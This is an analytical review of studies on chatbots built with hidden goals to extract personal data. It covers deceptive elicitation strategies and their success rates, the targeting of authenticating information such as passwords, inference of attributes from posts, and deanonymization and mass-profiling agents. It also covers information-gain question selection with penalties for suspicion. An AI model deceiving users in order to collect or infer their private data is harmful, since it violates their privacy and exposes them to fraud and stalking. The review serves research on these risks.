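The rule selects one of four strategies, most of which resemble techniques that human questioners use. "Facilitate" moves gradually from a harmless subject to a sensitive one. "Confront" makes a deliberately false statement. "Social influence" mentions what other people do or share, and "deceive" gives a misleading reason for wanting the information. The researchers also tested each strategy alone, a version that picked strategies at random, and a baseline with none.

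| Version | Chats that yielded at least one targeted item |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.7% |
| Confront only | 46.2% |
| Facilitate only | 49.5% |
| Social influence only | 53.5% |
| Random choice of strategy | 56.8% |
| Deceive only | 63.3% |
| Adaptive choice of strategy | 73.3% |

Unlike the benign chatbot in the London trial, this baseline had the same hidden goal as the other versions. It also went through the same softening step and lacked only the four strategies, so the table shows what the strategies added to a chatbot already trying to collect information. Even without them, the baseline obtained some personal information, though not necessarily the targeted kind, in 54.8 percent of chats.

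The false statement did worst of the four strategies. That is consistent with the Scharff experiment on incorrect claims, but the differences between strategies here are small enough that they are only weak evidence.

### Two baselines and six people per group

*Power of Words* gives two success rates for the targeted baseline, 32.7 percent and 20.2 percent. The researchers compare the first with the adaptive version's 73.3 percent, an increase of 124.2 percent. They compare the second with the 61.7 percent average for all chats that used strategies, which gives the 205.4 percent increase in the abstract. Both baseline rates are supposed to be the share of chats that yielded at least one targeted item, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ. The researchers may have averaged over categories in one case and over people in the other. If 32.7 percent is the right baseline for both comparisons,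 the abstract's increase shrinks to 89 percent.

The social influence version succeeded in 53.5 percent of chats, which is also hard to reconcile with its average of 0.31 targeted items per chat. If more than half of the chats yielded at least one item, the average should be above 0.5.

The small number of participants is a bigger problem. The trial had seven versions, each with and without a target, so its 84 participants were split across 14 conditions, with about six people in each. Each participant had nine chats, but chats with the same person are not independent tests. Disclosure rates also varied widely between people, with the lowest rate only 12.9 percent of the highest. In a group of six, replacing one person who never gives the targeted information with one who always does would raise the success rate by almost 17 points, which is about the size of the adaptive version's lead over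 random choice.

The main statistical test seems to treat the chats as independent observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The finding that strategies helped is more believable because all six versions that used them beat the baseline. The evidence that adapting to the person helps further is weak.

### Whether people gave up real credentials

Success depended heavily on the category of information. Targeting made little difference for lifestyle information, which chatbots obtained in 98.4 percent of chats when they targeted it and 89 percent when they had no target. For financial information, the rate was about 60 percent with a target and about 18 percent without one.

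Targeting had its clearest effect on authenticating information, which chatbots obtained in 43.7 percent of the chats that targeted it and in none of the untargeted ones. This is probably the most alarming result in either trial, because such information can help a criminal get into someone's accounts. The paper doesn't break the category down, so it is unclear how many participants revealed a password. It describes one attempt to obtain a work password, in which the user refused because of company policy.

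The researchers also didn't check whether the disclosures were true, because they wanted to protect participants' anonymity. Participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information, but many people in the London trial lied about something as minor as their age when a chatbot pressed them. Participants asked for an identity number could easily have invented one. Some of the 43.7 percent may therefore be worthless to an attacker, and there is no way to estimate how much.

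### Whether people noticed

The abstract of *Power of Words* states that users failed to detect the manipulation and rated the attacking chatbot as more empathetic and trustworthy. The ratings only partly support this. When the chatbot had no target, the adaptive version scored higher than the baseline for trust, usability and satisfaction. When it had a target, its scores on these scales were not significantly different from the baseline's. Here the main text reports significant differences between the versions on every scale, but the table of statistics gives a p-value of 0.15 for trust, which is not significant by the usual standard.

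None of the rating scales measured whether participants suspected a hidden aim. The researchers inferred from the good ratings and participants' comments that people hadn't noticed one. One participant thought the chatbot was asking for more information so that it could help better with the task. Another found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic. These comments are consistent with people taking the questions for good service, but someone can be satisfied with a chatbot and still wonder why it asks for a telephone number.

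Participants complained that the random version and several of the single-strategy ones wandered off the subject, and a few found even the adaptive version impersonal. A chatbot that keeps steering toward its target may do its stated task badly, which could help a user detect it. Chats about study yielded an average of 0.89 targeted items, compared with 0.54 for chats about everyday life, perhaps because questions about money or achievements fit more naturally into a conversation about studying.

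### Whether larger models collect more

The two trials' findings on model size appear to conflict. In the London trial, Llama 3 70B collected significantly more items than either of the smaller models, and participants did not see it as a greater privacy risk. In the Beijing trial, size made no significant difference. Targeted chats averaged 0.63 targeted items with GPT-4o, a large closed model from OpenAI, and 0.75 with Qwen-7B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

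The Beijing team used GPT-4o to write every reply and changed only the models that judged the user, chose a strategy and softened the wording. The result suggests that a small model can handle these background tasks. It doesn't support the team's conclusion that an attacker could manage with small models alone, because none of the replies were written by a small model.

Only Zhan and colleagues varied the model that talked to participants. Llama 3 70B conversed better than Mistral 7B. When a participant joked about dancing with squirrels, it responded with facts about squirrels before asking who the person lived with. But it also tended to ask several questions at once, which irritated some participants and gave it more chances to collect information. Mistral 7B often asked for personal data in the first two or three exchanges, then drifted into just answering questions. Some of the difference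 in the models' results may therefore reflect how persistently they followed instructions and how many questions they asked, as well as how well they conversed.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Models have since improved a great deal, particularly at following long instructions, so Mistral's drifting may no longer be much of an obstacle. Neither trial can show how much personal information a current model would collect.

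### Paid volunteers and short chats

Both teams paid people to talk to a chatbot. Paid participants may answer questions that would make an ordinary user close the page, because answering seems to be the job. Zhan and colleagues also excluded 30 people who had hardly interacted with their chatbot. That makes sense for a questionnaire about the experience, but an attacker would count those people as failures, so excluding them probably makes the chatbots look slightly more effective.

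Participants may also have trusted the chatbots because they trusted the university. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that people treated the 12 chatbots differently and that many gave false details even though Prolific already held the true ones. This is a good defence of the differences between versions, since trust in the researchers should have affected every version. It is less convincing for the overall level of disclosure, which might be lower with an unknown chatbot on the open web.

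Survey evidence suggests that feeling safe does matter. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a paper on simulating people's privacy choices, uses answers from 277 chatbot users surveyed by Zufferey and colleagues. Those who ran a model on their own computer reported sharing most kinds of information more often, which is consistent with feeling more in control.

Other features of the trials could have reduced disclosure. The volunteers were not necessarily looking for help with a real problem, and someone worried about a debt or a diagnosis might disclose far more. The chats were also short, with one session for each London participant and an average of fewer than six turns in the targeted Beijing chats. Neither trial shows whether people open up over several weeks or become bored and suspicious. The Beijing team had also told participants in advance that talking to chatbots could reveal private information,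 which may have made some more careful.

The Beijing researchers argue that their results are probably a lower bound, because technically minded students should be more careful about privacy than the general public. That is possible, but the trial had no other group to compare the students with, and students who use chatbots every day could just as easily be less careful with them.

Neither team revealed the full purpose of its study until the end, when participants could withdraw their data. This makes the trials useful as evidence on elicitation, because participants gave information about themselves without knowing that the researchers were counting it. But they knew they were in a study, whereas a real attacker would offer a travel planner or a companion with no consent form. Experiments that follow ordinary ethical rules can't fully reproduce those conditions.

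### Newer human trials

Neither trial seems to have a direct replication yet. The nearest large experiment from 2026, *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain talk to chatbots with hidden incentives, one of which was to extract data and erode the user's privacy. It measured how far people's beliefs changed rather than what they disclosed, so it is mainly about persuasion. Its participants were fairly trusting of AI as a source of information but more sceptical about sharing personal information with it. A useful replication would combine the London trial's larger sample and truth checks with the Beijing trial's specific targets, and would include a chatbot that asks for the same facts openly.

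## Inferring what people did not say

The chatbots in those trials mostly collected facts that people stated outright. A questioner can also ask about something harmless and infer the sensitive fact from the answer. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commenter who complains about always getting stuck at one intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". The comment names no city, but drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the commenter was there.

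A questioner who can infer a fact does not have to ask for it directly. Someone who would refuse to give their address may happily describe their commute, because that question sounds more innocent. People are also bad at noticing which remarks give them away. For *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) surveyed 240 Americans and found that they predicted such inferences only a little better than chance.

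### Personal attributes in Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues ran the first thorough test of how well language models make these inferences. They took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments, and looked for eight attributes. Two of the researchers read the comments, labeled every attribute they could infer, and rated how certain they were. They kept the 1,066 labels rated at least "quite certain". Nine models then read the same comments and gave three ranked guesses for each attribute.

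GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that matched the label 85.5 percent of the time and at least one match in its three guesses 95.2 percent of the time. The first guess from Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, matched 51 percent of the time, and the 70B version's matched 66 percent. Unlike the models, the researchers could see which Reddit forum each comment came from and could search the web in difficult cases.

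| Attribute | Number of labels | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age (within five years) | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income bracket | 40 | 62.5% |

The researchers spent 112 hours labelling the profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 labelled them in 27.5 minutes for about $20, so it was roughly 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. Part of the speed difference came from running eight requests at once, while each person worked on one profile at a time. Adjusted for this, GPT-4 was about 30 times faster. The cost saving doesn't depend on running requests in parallel, and it matters more to someone who wants to profile thousands of people.

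### How far to trust the 85 percent

The labels are human guesses, so Staab and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader. The researchers labelled about a quarter of the data twice. Where both readers were at least quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7 percent of those 222. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels. Labels that both readers agreed on can also be wrong, because the readers and GPT-4 would all misjudge a teenager who pretends to be 30.

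Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, offer a better check for age and sex because they take these facts from the users themselves, not from somebody interpreting the users' comments. They used 208 Reddit users who had stated their age and sex in their "flair", a short tag beside a username, although flair can be false or out of date. They then removed comments flagged as stating either fact directly. Staab and colleagues' method, running on the newer GPT-4o, was still right 92.1 percent of the time. Khan and colleagues' own system, which also records the posts behind each prediction, scored 84.6 percent.

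Base rates can also inflate accuracy. If nine in ten members of a forum are men, a program that always answers "male" will be right 90 percent of the time. Sex was the most common label in the Reddit test and also the attribute GPT-4 inferred most accurately. Giving all eight attributes equal weight lowers the overall score from 85.5 to about 81 percent. Still, base rates do not fully explain GPT-4's accuracy. Staab and colleagues also tested it on 1,900 Twitter users from a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, and it correctly identified the sex of 90.2 percent. The best specialised program in an earlier competition on similar data had reached 82.2 percent.

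The 95 percent top-three score deserves more suspicion. Sex had only two options in this test, so three guesses could hardly miss, and relationship status had four. The score is therefore not very informative for these two attributes, which make up over 40 percent of the labels.

The 85 percent figure also depends on the choice of material. The researchers took comments only from 381 forums that were likely to reveal personal attributes, such as forums for particular cities, and tested the models only where a human had found an answer. In about a quarter of the original labels, the commenter had more or less stated the fact. The figure therefore measures how often GPT-4 was right when there was something to find, not the share of Reddit users it could profile.

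### A chatbot that steers toward clues

Khan and colleagues found that their system's predictions typically relied on about 3 percent of a user's posts. Those posts alone were enough for a correct inference 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the same number of random posts. A questioner in a conversation can try to prompt such revealing remarks, whereas someone reading old posts depends on the user having already made them.

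Staab and colleagues built a chatbot to be an engaging conversation partner while secretly finding out the user's location, age and sex. After each message from the user, the model wrote a private summary of what it had learned and what to find out next, then a visible reply. It had an invented personality and shared made-up experiences before asking a related question, much like the reciprocal chatbots in the London trial. Researchers also study how a model can choose its next question well.

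GPT-4 also played the users, with 20 invented profiles, because the researchers thought that testing the chatbot on real people would raise serious ethical concerns. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2 percent of the time overall, and 60.3 percent of the time for location, 49.6 percent for age and 67.9 percent for sex.

Staab and colleagues describe these numbers as similar to GPT-4's results on real Reddit comments, but they are much lower for all three attributes. The 67.9 percent score for sex isn't far above the 50 percent that guessing would give if the profiles were evenly split. A bigger problem is that the simulated users were told not to reveal the three facts openly, but also to write specific, personal replies that strongly reflected their profiles. That is close to telling them to leave clues, and real people get no such instruction. The experiment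 also didn't include a chatbot without a hidden task for comparison, so it is unclear how much the steering helped. The experiment shows that a 2023 model could carry out the whole procedure, but it doesn't show how often the procedure would work on people.

### Inferring personality from a chat

*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) studied real people and included the comparison that the simulation lacked. The final sample was 566 Americans, who each exchanged 15 messages with a chatbot running on GPT-4. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about. Afterwards they took a 60-question test of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and GPT-4 estimated the same traits from the transcript.

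The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots. The assessing chatbot tried to draw out material relevant to the traits without the user noticing, another just tried to get to know the user, and the default was an ordinary helpful assistant.

| Chatbot | Average correlation with the personality test |
|---|---|
| Assessing | .443 |
| Getting acquainted | .218 |
| Default assistant | .117 |

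A correlation of 0 would mean that the estimates were useless, and a correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly with the test scores. At .443, the estimates account for about a fifth of the variation in people's test scores, while the default assistant's estimates, at .117, account for little more than 1 percent. A correlation of .443 is too weak for a confident judgement about one individual, but an advertiser or fraudster could use it to choose between two kinds of message for thousands of people.

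The same model made the estimates in all three cases, so the difference comes from the conversations. This is the clearest evidence that steering a chat improves what a model can infer about a real person.

Participants rated the assessing chatbot about as natural, pleasant and engaging as the one that was getting acquainted with them, with no consistent significant differences. They also rated it more natural than the default assistant. But Peters and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone suspected an assessment, and they had told participants to have a "real and meaningful" exchange if they wanted their responses to count, which may have encouraged openness.

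Later results from interview transcripts are weaker. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences, and concluded that the models were limited at inferring personality. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reported that every correlation stayed below .26, even after fine-tuning. The models in these studies had no control over the questions, so the results may be more comparable to those from Peters and colleagues' getting-acquainted chatbot than to those from the assessing one. If so, they don't contradict the higher figure, but they suggest that personality is much harder than age or location to infer from a conversation about something else.

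### How few answers identify a person

A questioner who wants to identify someone can combine several ordinary answers. Information theory can measure how much each answer helps. An answer that fits a share *p* of the population carries log2(1/*p*) bits of information. An answer that fits half the population carries one bit, and each further bit halves the number of candidates again. Picking one person out of 1,000,000 takes about 19.9 bits.

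Suppose a chatbot user lives in a city of 1,000,000 people and reveals four facts:

| Fact | Share who fit | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 500,000 |
| Year of age | 1 in 60 | 5.9 | 8,333 |
| Occupation | 1 in 500 | 9.0 | 17 |
| District | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The four answers add up to 19.2 bits, which narrows the candidates to about 1.7 people on average. Most people would give any one of these answers to a stranger. Some combinations fit nobody and others fit several people, but one more detail would often be enough to identify the person.

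The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, so that one in ten people live in the district whatever their sex, age or job. Real answers are often correlated. If the occupation is bottling and the plant is in that district, perhaps a quarter of the city's bottlers live there. Learning the district then adds only 2 bits instead of 3.3, and about four people remain. The correct *p* at each step is the share of people who fit the new answer among those who fit all the earlier ones. Correlated answers carry less information on average than the sum suggests, but an unusual combination carries more. If only one bottler in 100 lived in the district, learning that a particular bottler lived there would add 6.6 bits and probably rule out everyone else.

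Errors weaken the result further. Staab and colleagues counted an age as correct if it was within five years, so 11 of the 60 years fit, and the example leaves about 18 people instead of 1.7. A wrong answer is worse because it removes the right person from the list. If GPT-4's errors on the Reddit data were independent, it would get sex, age, occupation and location all correct for a little under half of people, and many of those locations would be cities, not districts. This is one reason a questioner may prefer to hear a fact from the person, even when a model can make a good guess.

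The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, full date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87 percent of the US population. A full date of birth carries about 8.5 bits more information than age in years.

### From a profile to a name

Since 2025, researchers have tested systems that do much more of this work on their own. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, which uses four language model agents, one each to plan the work, collect a user's posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions. The team tested it on Twitter posts after masking names, places and numbers. They could check the results for researchers and doctoral students against their homepages, and 90 to 91 percent of the attributes inferred with GPT-5 were correct. A profile took about 30 seconds and cost 59 cents with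 GPT-4.

The team also entered the inferred attributes of the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles into LinkedIn's search filters. This left fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, filtering by location, occupation, education and gender left a single person. That person's age and language also matched, which is good evidence of a correct match but not proof.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their activity there. The 338 users in the test had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. They summarised each user's activity, turned the summary into a search request without names, links or other direct identifiers, and gave it to an agent that could search the web. The agent identified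 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In a larger test, they tried to match LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, the system found 45.1 percent of the accounts it was looking for, compared with 0.1 percent for an older statistical method. The researchers point out that people who link their real name to an account probably try less hard to hide, so these figures may overestimate success against careful users.

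They also tested interviews in which an AI asked scientists about their work, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. From 33 transcripts that mentioned past research, the agent identified nine scientists, although the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. The interviewer hadn't set out to identify anyone, but the scientists' descriptions of their projects were enough for the agent to do so.

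*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents doing a harmless task sometimes linked anonymous records to individuals without being told to. In the paper's hardest test with film ratings from the anonymised Netflix Prize dataset, agents identified 79.2 percent of people, compared with 56.0 percent for the classical method.

By late 2026, some models could recognise people from their writing alone. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models who had written a text, without giving them web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous machine learning conference reviews that had never been public. It also gave the username behind 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users. Success depended on how much of the person's writing was in the model's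 training data, so this mainly threatens people who have published a lot. Other models did much worse. *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says GPT-6.1 Sol named 22.3 percent of the reviewers and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4 percent.

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, December 2026) reports the broadest test so far. An agent investigated consenting volunteers using sources that anyone can search online. It answered intrusive questions about their families, relationships and locations as well as professional investigators did, at one eighteenth of the cost. In one case, it compared the timelines of two relationships and found an affair that the volunteer had thought was well hidden. In another, it worked out a home address from the letters and numbers in a family's email domain.

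爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, adds that 89 volunteers read the full dossiers about themselves and rated their accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. An attacker with such a dossier may not need elicitation, or may need it only for the few facts that never reached the internet. The dossier would also supply the prior knowledge that the Scharff technique requires.

### Confident profiles of the wrong person

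Even an accurate system can name many wrong people when most of its targets aren't in the database. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

precision = π·T / (π·T + π·M + (1 − π)·F)

Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and π is the share of targets who have a true match in the database. T is how often the system finds that match, M is how often it picks someone else instead, and F is how often it names someone when there is no match.

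Suppose a hypothetical system has T at 45 percent and both M and F at 0.5 percent. If every target has a match, about 99 percent of its answers are correct. If only one target in 100 has a match, the same system names about 45 people correctly and 50 wrongly among 10,000 targets, so only about 47 percent of its answers are correct.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that, with a more cautious setting, their method could keep 90 percent precision when only one target in 10,000 has a match, while still finding about 9 percent of the matches that exist. They warn that estimates for such rare matches are very uncertain. Even at 90 percent precision, one in ten of the names the method returns would be wrong.

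A fraudster who makes such a mistake and sends a tailored message to the wrong person loses a few cents, but someone whom a stalker, employer or government wrongly connects to an account may have trouble proving that it isn't theirs. The system's confidence scores may not help much in spotting these mistakes. AutoProfiler gave one of its two highest scores to over 98 percent of the attributes it inferred about Reddit users. In a random sample of 1,000 attributes, the researchers judged every one with such a score to be correct, but they could not check them against the users' actual lives.

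A questioner can easily catch such errors in conversation. Scharff's tactic of making claims instead of asking questions also tests inferences. If the stranger in the dog group guessed from Marta's early walks that she worked at a bakery, and said so, Marta would probably mention the bottling plant.

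## Models trained to ask questions, and AI interviewers

The chatbots in the London and Beijing trials got their questioning strategies from prompts. A developer can instead train a model by rewarding it for questions that get useful answers. So far, researchers have done this mainly to make assistants more helpful, and they have tested these models almost entirely on simulated users. AI interviewers in social research have questioned real people, but they were prompted rather than trained this way, and the interviewees had consented.

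### Choosing the next question

An answer is useful if it reduces uncertainty about whatever the questioner wants to know. Expected information gain is the size of that reduction, averaged over the answers the person might give. The measure goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956, and by this standard the best next question is the one with the highest expected gain:

expected gain = H(X) − Σ P(a) · H(X | a)

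X is the unknown fact, and H(X) is its entropy, the average number of bits needed to determine it. P(a) is the chance of getting answer a, and H(X | a) is the entropy that remains after that answer. When all possibilities are equally likely, entropy is log2 of their number.

Suppose the stranger in the dog group had learned where Marta works but not when. The plant has early, day, late and night shifts, and the stranger thinks Marta is equally likely to work any of them, so the uncertainty is log2(4), or 2 bits. The stranger could ask whether she is usually home for dinner, which is true of workers on the early and day shifts, or whether she works nights.

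| Question | Answer | Chance | Shifts still possible | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home for dinner? | Yes | 1/2 | Early, day | 1 |
| Home for dinner? | No | 1/2 | Late, night | 1 |
| Works nights? | Yes | 1/4 | Night | 0 |
| Works nights? | No | 3/4 | Early, day, late | 1.58 |

The dinner question leaves 1 bit of uncertainty whatever the answer, so its expected gain is 1 bit. The night question leaves an average of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, for an expected gain of 0.81. The dinner question is better, even though the night question might remove all the uncertainty with one answer.

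This assumes that people answer reliably. If one person in ten gave the wrong answer about dinner, the gain from that question would fall to 0.53 bits and the night question would be better. The formula also ignores suspicion, so a covert questioner would have to subtract a penalty for any question that might alarm the target. *Power of Words* did roughly this by having a model check each draft reply for intrusiveness.

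*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary language models for this calculation, without retraining them. Before each question, the model lists possible solutions, and the system discards any that conflict with earlier answers. The model then proposes several questions, and the system estimates the expected gain of each and asks the one with the highest estimate.

The researchers tested the method on Twenty Questions, a game in which the player identifies something by asking yes-or-no questions. The method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model for an informative question. With GPT-4o and a set of 100 celebrities, the rate rose from 45 to 86 percent. When GPT-4o chose among the same kind of candidate questions by its own judgement, it succeeded only 50 percent of the time. The explicit calculation therefore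 helped, at least for models of that generation, though newer ones may choose better questions unaided.

One of the paper's examples shows why an unpredictable answer isn't always informative. Someone trying to identify a mystery celebrity could ask whether the celebrity prefers thrash metal or death metal. But the answer would be hard to predict even for someone who knew who the celebrity was, so learning it hardly helps identify them.

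Another language model gave all the answers in these games, and the setup gave it no reason to lie. Choudhury and colleagues also tried the method on 200 invented film fans, asking each five questions, and found a smaller improvement. The earlier *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) used similar statistics, but its system could only ask people to compare pairs of options on a fixed set of features.

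### Rewards for learning about the user

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) did test their questioner on real people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, though they prompted it instead of training it. GPT-4 had five minutes to ask each participant about one subject, such as which articles they liked to read, when it is acceptable to steal bread, or what counts as a valid email address. It then predicted the person's decisions on new cases. The researchers compared this with other ways of collecting preferences, across 388 participants in total.

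In six of ten comparisons, the questioning methods led to better predictions than a paragraph written by the participant, although not all of the differences were statistically significant. Participants generally found answering the questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph. People also described their own preferences poorly. One wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. Questions can bring out things that people would not have thought to mention, which is useful both to an assistant trying to help them and to someone gathering intelligence.

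*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to ask questions instead of prompting it to. The researchers cite work suggesting that the usual training on human ratings makes models less inclined to ask follow-up questions. To reverse this, they had a small model, Mistral 7B, question a second model that played an invented person with an everyday request. GPT-4, which could see the person's full profile, wrote an ideal reply to the request. For each combination of person and request, the researchers generated ten conversations of up to three questions and kept the one that made the ideal reply most probable. They fine-tuned the small model on those conversations and repeated the process.

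After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's 72 percent of the time. It is unclear how much of this came from better questions. When the original model wrote replies based on the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57 percent and then fell back to 50, which is chance. Andukuri and colleagues think the original model hadn't learned to use such conversations. The result still suggests that much of the trained model's advantage came from better use of the answers.

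STaR-GATE judges a whole conversation at once, which does not show which question helped. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, gave the model a bonus after every turn instead. A separate model reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each possible type of user. The bonus is the increase in the probability of the correct type:

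bonus = p(correct type, after the turn) − p(correct type, before the turn)

If a question raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the bonus is 0.4. Asking the same thing again earns no bonus. Another version uses the increase in the logarithm of the probability. Its average over users and answers is the expected information gain if the estimated probabilities are accurate.

The main test used simulated students who preferred either lectures and stories or hands-on activities. The teacher trained with the bonus learned to ask about this preference in its first turn. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rated its lessons as better suited to the student in 75 percent of comparisons with a teacher trained without the bonus, but rated the other teacher's overall conversation quality higher about 60 percent of the time. The logarithmic version won 74 percent of comparisons on personalisation and 57.5 percent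 on quality.

Two of the less successful rewards would also cause problems for an attacker. When the researchers rewarded current accuracy at each turn instead of improvement, the model dragged conversations out to collect more bonuses. When they rewarded certainty, correct or not, the model tried to make students look like one particular type. In one conversation, it kept pushing hands-on activities on a student who had asked for stories. A questioner trained this way could produce confident but wrong profiles.

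Two types of student are also much easier to tell apart than real people. Wan and colleagues built a harder task, in which a fitness adviser had to recommend exercise to users with 20 attributes, including age, injuries and personality. They report that a scripted adviser succeeded 88 percent of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that the training works on this task.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) describes a newer reward with two parts. One part increases with each new piece of information in an answer, up to a cap that keeps a single very productive question from dominating the training. The other estimates how well the rest of the conversation will go after the question. A question that produces nothing new incurs a penalty for the wasted turn.

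That penalty makes sense for an assistant with a busy user, but it would discourage the nonpertinent questions that the US Army manual describes as essential to elicitation. A model trained on this reward might become efficient and rather abrupt. To learn small talk, it would need a reward that credited harmless questions for what the person revealed several turns later.

### Interview transcripts and reluctant defendants

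In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) use a reward that can do this. They collected 2,281 interviews between people, including oral histories, court proceedings, academic interviews and journalism. They scored each question by the number of new names, places, dates and similar items in the reply, plus a discounted count of those that came up later in the conversation. They then trained three small open-weight models to favour the kinds of questions that had scored well.

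The trained models sounded more like human interviewers. In academic interviews, one version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote questions averaging about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) after training, compared with 40 when the researchers only prompted it and 17 for the real interviewers. It is doubtful that its questions were better, because crowd workers rated the prompted model's questions above the trained models' on all five scales, and even above the real interviewers' questions. De Lima and Yang suggest the raters favoured fuller, more polished questions.

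The models only had to supply the next line of an existing transcript, so nobody answered their questions. The study shows that training can make a model imitate interviewers, but it didn't test whether the model's questions get people to say more.

*RPS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying guarded targets, because it is about information that people know but would prefer to keep to themselves. The researchers trained a small program to choose a questioning style at each turn, such as open-ended exploration, checking specific details or pointing out gaps in the story. A larger language model, which they did not train, then writes the question in that style. The reward is the share of the still-missing information that an answer provides, so a small discovery late in the conversation still counts.

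The model openly played a lawyer, and another model played the defendant in cases based on Chinese criminal records. Wang and colleagues told the simulated defendants to avoid revealing facts that would hurt them. By the end of the conversations, switching between styles worked better than using a single style or letting a language model devise its own strategy.

This result is hard to interpret because the score measures how closely the extracted statements match true facts of the case, on average, not how many facts the questioner obtained. A questioner who obtained one fact exactly could outscore another who obtained ten roughly. The overall score also combines damaging facts with harmless ones, so it doesn't show how often a defendant revealed a damaging fact.

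The method also assumes that people will reveal damaging information if the question is appropriate and specific enough, but some will lie, change the subject or leave.

None of the trained systems described here questioned a live person. This matters because Li and colleagues, who tried replacing their participants with simulated ones, found that the simulations worked well for articles and email addresses but poorly for moral questions. Training research could copy the design of *InterviewPlayground* (2026), which had five AI interviewers question 450 real people on three topics, then ran the same interviewers on simulated participants and compared the results.

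### AI interviewers and real people

Social researchers have tested AI interviewers, most of them set up with prompts, on many more people. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), for example, used system prompts to set the interviewer's role, neutrality and follow-up strategy. Research assistants then tested the interviewer by pretending to be difficult respondents.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, compared AI and human interviewers by randomly assigning university students to a text interview with one or the other about times they needed help with their studies. The AI was a 7-billion-parameter model with no special training for interviews, and the two human interviewers had some training but were not experts. Students knew which kind of interviewer they had.

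| Average per interview | AI (20 interviews) | Human (21 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Time to write a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Text from the student | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Length of each answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The interviews took about the same time, with medians of 28.9 minutes for the AI and 28.3 for the humans. The AI collected 65 percent more text because it asked questions faster. The differences in answer length and specificity were not statistically significant, but with only 41 students, the study could have missed a moderate human advantage.

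The setting also suited the AI. Typing slowed the human interviewers down, and the interview guide left out the friendly introduction they would normally use to build rapport. The researchers discarded four more AI interviews from the first day, when the system malfunctioned and repeated questions.

A covert chatbot posing as a person would benefit less from speed in any single conversation. It would have to delay its replies, because nobody reads a long message and writes a thoughtful answer in three seconds. It could still talk to many people at once.

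Five of the 20 students with an AI interviewer used a button to skip questions, while none of the 21 with a human did. Guven and colleagues can't tell whether the students found it easier to refuse a machine or were annoyed by the AI's many follow-up questions. If refusing a machine is easier, a chatbot that admits to being one may struggle to get answers to the questions that matter most to an attacker.

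Larger studies mostly compare AI interviews with written surveys. In *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, Chopra and Haaland (2023) had an AI interview 381 people about why they did not invest in the stock market. A majority said they preferred this to being interviewed by a human. In a summary of the project, Chopra and Haaland (2025) add that the interviews outperformed open-ended survey questions and predicted people's economic behaviour six months later. This suggests that many of the answers were sincere, since invented ones would be unlikely to predict behaviour.

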